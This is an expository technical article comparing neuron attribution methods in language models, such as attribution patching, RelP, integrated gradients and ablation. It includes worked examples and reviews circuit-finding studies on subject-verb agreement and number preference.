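Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient with respect to that activation estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Computing this score for all neurons takes one forward and one backward pass. The gradient accounts for the neuron's value vector and the response of later layers, but the score is a first-order estimate and is inaccurate when the gradient changes between the current activation and zero.

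Two small examples from Dhamdhere and colleagues, slightly corrected here, show errors in both directions. Suppose the output is min(m, 1) and m is 2. The slope is zero, so the score is zero, yet zeroing the neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0. (The paper prints max, but the argument needs min.) Now suppose the output is max(m − 1, 0) and m is 1.1. The slope is 1 and the score is 1.1, yet zeroing the neuron lowers the output by only 0.1. (The paper puts the activation just below 1, where the slope is actually zero.)

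Attribution patching replaces the zero reference with m′, the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt:

score = (m − m′) · d

Computing the score requires one extra forward pass, for the second prompt. If the two prompts are "The parents" and "The parent", the score estimates how much a neuron contributes to choosing "are" over "is".

The slope can still mislead. Suppose a neuron raises a logit by 1 per unit of activation, and also feeds a later ReLU neuron that lowers the same logit once m exceeds 0.8:

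F(m) = m − 0.95 · max(m − 0.8, 0)

At m = 1 the effects of the two routes nearly cancel, so the slope is 0.05. With m′ = 0, attribution patching gives a score of 0.05, but the actual change is 0.81, because the later neuron switches off early as m falls from 1 to 0. With m′ = 0.9, the score and the actual change are both 0.005. The estimate is therefore most reliable when the contrasting prompt changes the activation only a little.

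*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) says that attribution patching loses accuracy particularly in deep models, citing Kramár and colleagues (2024), who proposed a corrected version, AtP*, to make it more reliable.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the slope d with a coefficient ρ, which comes from a simplified backward pass:

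score = (m − m′) · ρ

The forward pass is unchanged. On the way back, RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants:

- It holds the divisor in each normalization at its current value.
- It holds the attention weights fixed, so a change in the stream can alter what attention passes on but not where it looks.
- In GELU(z) = zΦ(z), it holds Φ(z) fixed and lets only z vary. It does the same with the corresponding factor in SiLU.
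- At a gated neuron, it halves the coefficient that flows back through each of the two factors.

The halving prevents double counting. If an activation is the product of a and b, then multiplying either input by the activation's slope with respect to that input gives ab. Without the halving, the two inputs would together receive twice the neuron's credit.

RelP's rule for GELU matters most near the function's minimum, at an input of about −0.75. GELU is flat there, so if a later neuron has that input, the ordinary gradient through it is about zero and the components that feed it get almost no attribution by that path. RelP replaces the zero slope with Φ(−0.75), which is about 0.23.

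Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked both methods against activation patching, which makes each replacement and reruns the model. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Attribution patching should do better on single neurons than 0.006 suggests, because replacing one neuron usually changes the residual stream far less than replacing a whole layer's output.

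Treating parts of the model as constants also leaves out some real effects. For example, RelP should score entropy neurons close to zero because it holds the normalization divisor fixed. Its scores also exclude any effect a neuron has by changing a later head's attention pattern.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients deals with a changing slope by averaging it along a path. For a neuron that moves from m′ to m in n equal steps,

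score = (m − m′) × (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n

where d_k is the slope after step k. In the cancellation example, ten steps from 0 to 1 give eight slopes of 1 and two of 0.05, so the score is 0.81, which is exactly the effect of zeroing the neuron.

If only one neuron moves and the others stay fixed, integrated gradients with enough steps always reproduces the effect of replacing that neuron's activation. But this takes several passes per neuron, while ablation takes one. To reduce the computation, researchers move many neurons along the path together and compute all their gradients at each step. The scores then divide up a joint effect and can differ from the effects of single ablations. For example, suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 and the output is min(m_1 + m_2, 1), so either neuron alone is enough for an output of 1. Zeroing one of them changes nothing, and gradient × activation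 is zero for both, but moving both from 0 to 1 together gives each a score of 0.5.

Conductance moves the model's input instead of the neurons. It follows a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image or an all-zero embedding, to the real one and lets the activations change as they will. Arora and colleagues give a form that is easy to compute:

conductance = d_1 (m_1 − m_0) + d_2 (m_2 − m_1) + … + d_n (m_n − m_(n−1))

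Here m_k is the neuron's activation at step k. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the conductances of a layer's neurons add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input. In a transformer, though, the residual stream bypasses every MLP layer, so the neurons of one MLP layer account for only part of that change.

Conductance can also assign credit to a neuron that is inactive on the real input. Suppose that along the path from baseline to input, a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1 where the output's slope with respect to it is 2, then falls back to 0 where the slope is 0.5. Its conductance is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, even though zeroing the neuron on the real input would change nothing. In a language model, the intermediate points on the path are mixtures of embeddings that correspond to no text, so their contributions to conductance are hard to interpret.

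Ablating each neuron requires no assumption about slopes, but the result still depends on the replacement value and on self-repair. The table gives the cost of scoring every neuron on one prompt or pair of prompts:

| Measure | Score | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | \|m\| | 1 forward |
| Gradient × activation | m · d | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching | (m − m′) · d | 2 forward, 1 backward |
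| RelP | (m − m′) · ρ | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | (m − m′) × average d | about n forward, n backward |
| Conductance | sum of d_k (m_k − m_(k−1)) | about n forward, n backward |
| Ablation | change in F after replacing m | 1 forward per neuron |

### How straight the line is in real models

The faults of the one-pass measures matter only if neurons in real models have strongly curved effects. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured these curves directly. For factual prompts that a model answers correctly, they shifted one randomly chosen neuron's activation by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct token. They tested two BERT models, which fill in masked words, and five text generators from the Llama and Qwen families.

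A neuron counted as linear if shifts in its activation within ±2 had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the changes in the correct token's probability. By this criterion, 92% to 97% of the neurons were linear in six of the seven models, and 65% were in Qwen2.5-7B. Correlations fell as the shifts grew. Raising the activation increased that probability for about half of the neurons and lowered it for the other half.

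A neuron's effect on the output can be somewhat curved and still have a correlation of 0.95. For example, a neuron just meets that threshold if a shift of x changes the output by x + 0.318x², even though a shift of +2 then raises the output by 3.27 and a shift of −2 lowers it by only 0.73. Even so, the results suggest that m · d usually estimates the effect of zeroing one neuron reasonably well when its activation is below about 2.

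The neuron empirical gradient is the slope of the best straight line through these points. It differs from neuron to neuron, so the same shift in activation can have very different effects. The slopes were also spread widely, with no small group of neurons accounting for most of their total size. Zhao and colleagues then asked how well cheaper scores predict the slope:

| Model | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Log probability increase | Gradient × sign of activation |
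| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT base | −0.89 | 0.74 | – | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.13 | 0.59 | – | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.29 | – | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.51 | – | 0.73 |

The last column shows their own method, NeurGrad. On Llama-2-7B, it took 0.16 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for integrated gradients and 6 seconds for the log probability increase that Yu and Ananiadou proposed.

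It is unclear why the gradient has to be multiplied by the sign of the activation. Zhao and colleagues explain the linearity by a first-order expansion, in which the slope is the gradient itself. Multiplying by the sign gives the slope with respect to |m| instead of m, so the experiment may in effect have shifted the size of each activation. This would fit the table. BERT uses GELU, whose outputs are mostly slightly negative, and BERT's gradients have the wrong sign almost throughout. In the gated models, activations take both signs, and the plain gradient has little correlation with the slope.

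The comparison is also weaker evidence against the other scores than it appears. Integrated gradients and log probability increase estimate what a neuron contributes at its current activation, while the empirical gradient measures the effect of one more unit of activation. A neuron with an activation of 0.01 can have a steep slope and contribute almost nothing. The slope also depends on the neuron's unit of activation, which is arbitrary. In another test on Llama-2-7B, Zhao and colleagues selected up to 16 neurons by each score and shifted their activations by the same amount, between 0.1 and 1. The neurons selected by NeurGrad raised the correct token's probability most, but equal shifts inherently favour neurons with steep slopes.

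The linear estimate was still fairly good for groups of neurons. When Zhao and colleagues shifted 4,096 random neurons at once by up to 0.5, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of at least 0.7 in both models tested. The correlation was higher for smaller groups.

### A circuit of about 100 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether gradient-based scores can find a small set of neurons that controls a behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard set of subject-verb agreement tasks, in which the model continues phrases such as "The athlete that the managers" with a singular or plural verb. Some templates put a relative clause or another noun between the subject and the verb. For each of four templates, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, built a circuit from the highest-scoring ones and tested it on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at different token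 positions as separate neurons.

The output Y is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Let Y_0 be its value when every neuron is mean-ablated. Two measures describe a circuit C:

faithfulness = (Y with everything outside C ablated − Y_0) / (Y of the full model − Y_0)

completeness = (Y with C itself ablated − Y_0) / (Y of the full model − Y_0)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is good. Suppose Y is 4 in the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If Y is 3.8 when only the circuit is left intact, faithfulness is 0.94. If Y is 0.9 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.11.

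Arora and colleagues report that a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control agreement. With RelP, about 200 neurons brought both measures close to their ideal values, while integrated gradients with ten backward passes needed more neurons to do the same. The choice of unit made an even larger difference. With integrated gradients, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP output. With RelP, neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported these conclusions.

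The faithfulness test fixes nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons at their average activations, yet the model's preference between two verb forms barely changes. This is strong evidence that the neurons outside the circuit carry little further information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The model may still need these neurons, because the averages preserve whatever they contribute to every sentence of this kind.

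These experiments did not include a ranking by activation alone, so they can't show how much worse the activation proxy would have done. Arora and colleagues fault Ameisen and colleagues, who chose neurons by an activation threshold, for not also trying the gradient-based method used for the learned features. The measure closest to activation in Arora and colleagues' own experiments is a version of RelP that multiplies m by ρ and uses no contrasting prompt. It also found small, faithful circuits.

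In a more elaborate test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. They then picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

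They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor α between −4 and 4, where α = 1 changes nothing and α = 0 is zero ablation. This changed the model's top answer for every one of the six groups except the neurons for "state". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent effect across the questions. For most of them, varying its factor between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

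The steering results confirm that some of the chosen neurons have the effects their descriptions suggest. But Arora and colleagues show the result for only one chosen factor per group, and a factor such as −4 can push activations far outside their normal range. Also, only neurons with positive scores can pass the threshold, so it excludes even neurons that work strongly against the answer.

### Screening first and intervening afterwards

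In practice, researchers use a cheap score to narrow the field and an intervention to test what is left. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, an ungated model with 131,072 MLP neurons. Their procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. They wrote 400 training pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and chose as the output the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. On separate evaluation pairs, the model preferred the right verb for both sentences 94.8% of the time.
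2. They gave every neuron a RelP score with zero as the reference, m · ρ. This took about 40 seconds per token position on one graphics processor.
3. They collected 21 candidates, mostly from the top of this ranking, and added a few that they had found with a different method.
4. They removed each candidate in turn, dropped the one whose removal mattered least and repeated this until 18 neurons remained. Ten are at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb. One attention head connects them.
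5. They intervened on the 18 neurons and the head together, using 192 new pairs. The preference for the correct verb was 3.48 in the intact model. Mean ablation lowered it to 0.76. Giving the components their activations from the partner sentence reversed it to −2.29, where swapping the whole sentence would give −3.48.
6. To check the rejected neurons, they repeated both interventions on all the neurons in the same layers and positions. This added more than 114,000 neurons to the 18 but moved the results only a little further, to 0.58 and −2.64.
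7. They tried the circuit on other sentence types and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. Mean ablation removed between 67% and 86% of the preference.

Each intervention took one to two seconds, so ablating every neuron separately at a single position would have taken at least 36 hours.

The check in step 6 covers only part of the model. Yao and colleagues left out the first MLP layer because ablating it damages predictions in general. They don't claim to have found the complete mechanism, and they say that another attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

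They also tested how much the ranking depends on the details of the score. Using the difference m − m′ instead of m left the order of the top 50 neurons unchanged, and 944 of the top 1,024 were the same. This agreement might seem to show that the reference hardly matters, but it probably owes much to the design. The pairs are balanced, so half of the original sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones. Suppose a neuron has an activation of a on singular sentences and b on plural ones. The output is the preference for the correct verb, so the coefficient changes sign between the two kinds, from ρ to about −ρ. The average score with zero as the reference is then

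½ (aρ − bρ) = ½ (a − b) ρ

which is half the score with the partner sentence as the reference. Any constant part of the activation cancels, and the two rankings should nearly coincide. With prompts of only one kind, the constant part would remain.

Including the routes through later MLP layers, which the original scores ignored, had a much larger effect. When Yao and colleagues did this, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. All 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 with or without those routes. The top of the ranking was therefore stable, but further down, the choice of routes could determine whether a neuron ranked 300th or 3,000th.

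### When two screens disagree

The score used to screen neurons can determine whether a neuron is ever tested. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied why language models favour certain numbers when asked to pick one between 1 and 30, as when Qwen3-4B often picks 17. They compared prompts for different ranges and scored neurons in the last quarter of the layers in two ways. The forward score multiplies the difference in activation by the value vector's direct effect on the first digit. The gradient score uses attribution patching, with the preference between two complete numbers as the output.

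They pooled the top twenty neurons from each ranking, kept twenty, and tested them by replacing and zeroing their activations. The neuron they selected, in layer 29, ranked first by the gradient score and 31st by the forward score, so it would not have been tested if they had used the forward score alone. The forward score leaves out the layers after the neuron and also measures a different output from the gradient score, so it isn't clear which difference caused the low rank.

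Zeroing this neuron raised the share of replies equal to 17 from 2% to 77% across 16 new wordings of a request for a number between 1 and 40. This is a less convincing test of screening because Huang and Liu had already come across the neuron in earlier ablations.

On one prompt, the neuron's activation was −9.86, so a signed ranking would have put the neuron near the bottom. Raising the activation to −8.04 changed the model's answer from 17 to 15. Before the edit, the two answers had nearly equal probabilities. On another prompt, where 17 was by far the most probable answer, a slightly larger edit shifted the probabilities in the same direction but left the answer unchanged.

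Huang and Liu swapped the same neuron's activation between prompts that asked for all numbers to be equally likely and prompts with the other instruction. This moved the output distribution by 0.009, on a scale where 1 means that it fully matches the other prompt's distribution. Setting the activation to zero has a strong effect, but its natural variation accounts for almost none of the difference in output between the two instructions.

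### Testing the neurons that the screen rejected

As a control, Huang and Liu zeroed 100 random neurons with value vectors of similar length. In Qwen3-4B, none raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. This suggests that large effects are rare, but a sample of 100 is too small to rule out that the screen missed some. If 3% of the model's 350,208 neurons (more than 10,000) had a large effect, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

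Ablating all the rejected neurons together, as in the faithfulness test, covers them in a single pass, but opposing effects can cancel. Testing them in several groups makes it less likely that such cancellation goes unnoticed, and a second score with different weaknesses can suggest which neurons to test individually. Yao and colleagues used integrated gradients in this way, and it agreed with RelP on 44 of the top 50 neurons.

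If neurons were screened by activation, the ones most worth testing are those that are weakly active on the current prompt but strongly active on a contrasting one. For example, the subject neurons in Pythia-1b are highly active on plural nouns, but about as active on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns. A list of the most active neurons for "The key to the cabinet" could easily omit them, even though replacing their activations and those of the rest of the circuit with their values for a plural subject makes the model prefer "are".
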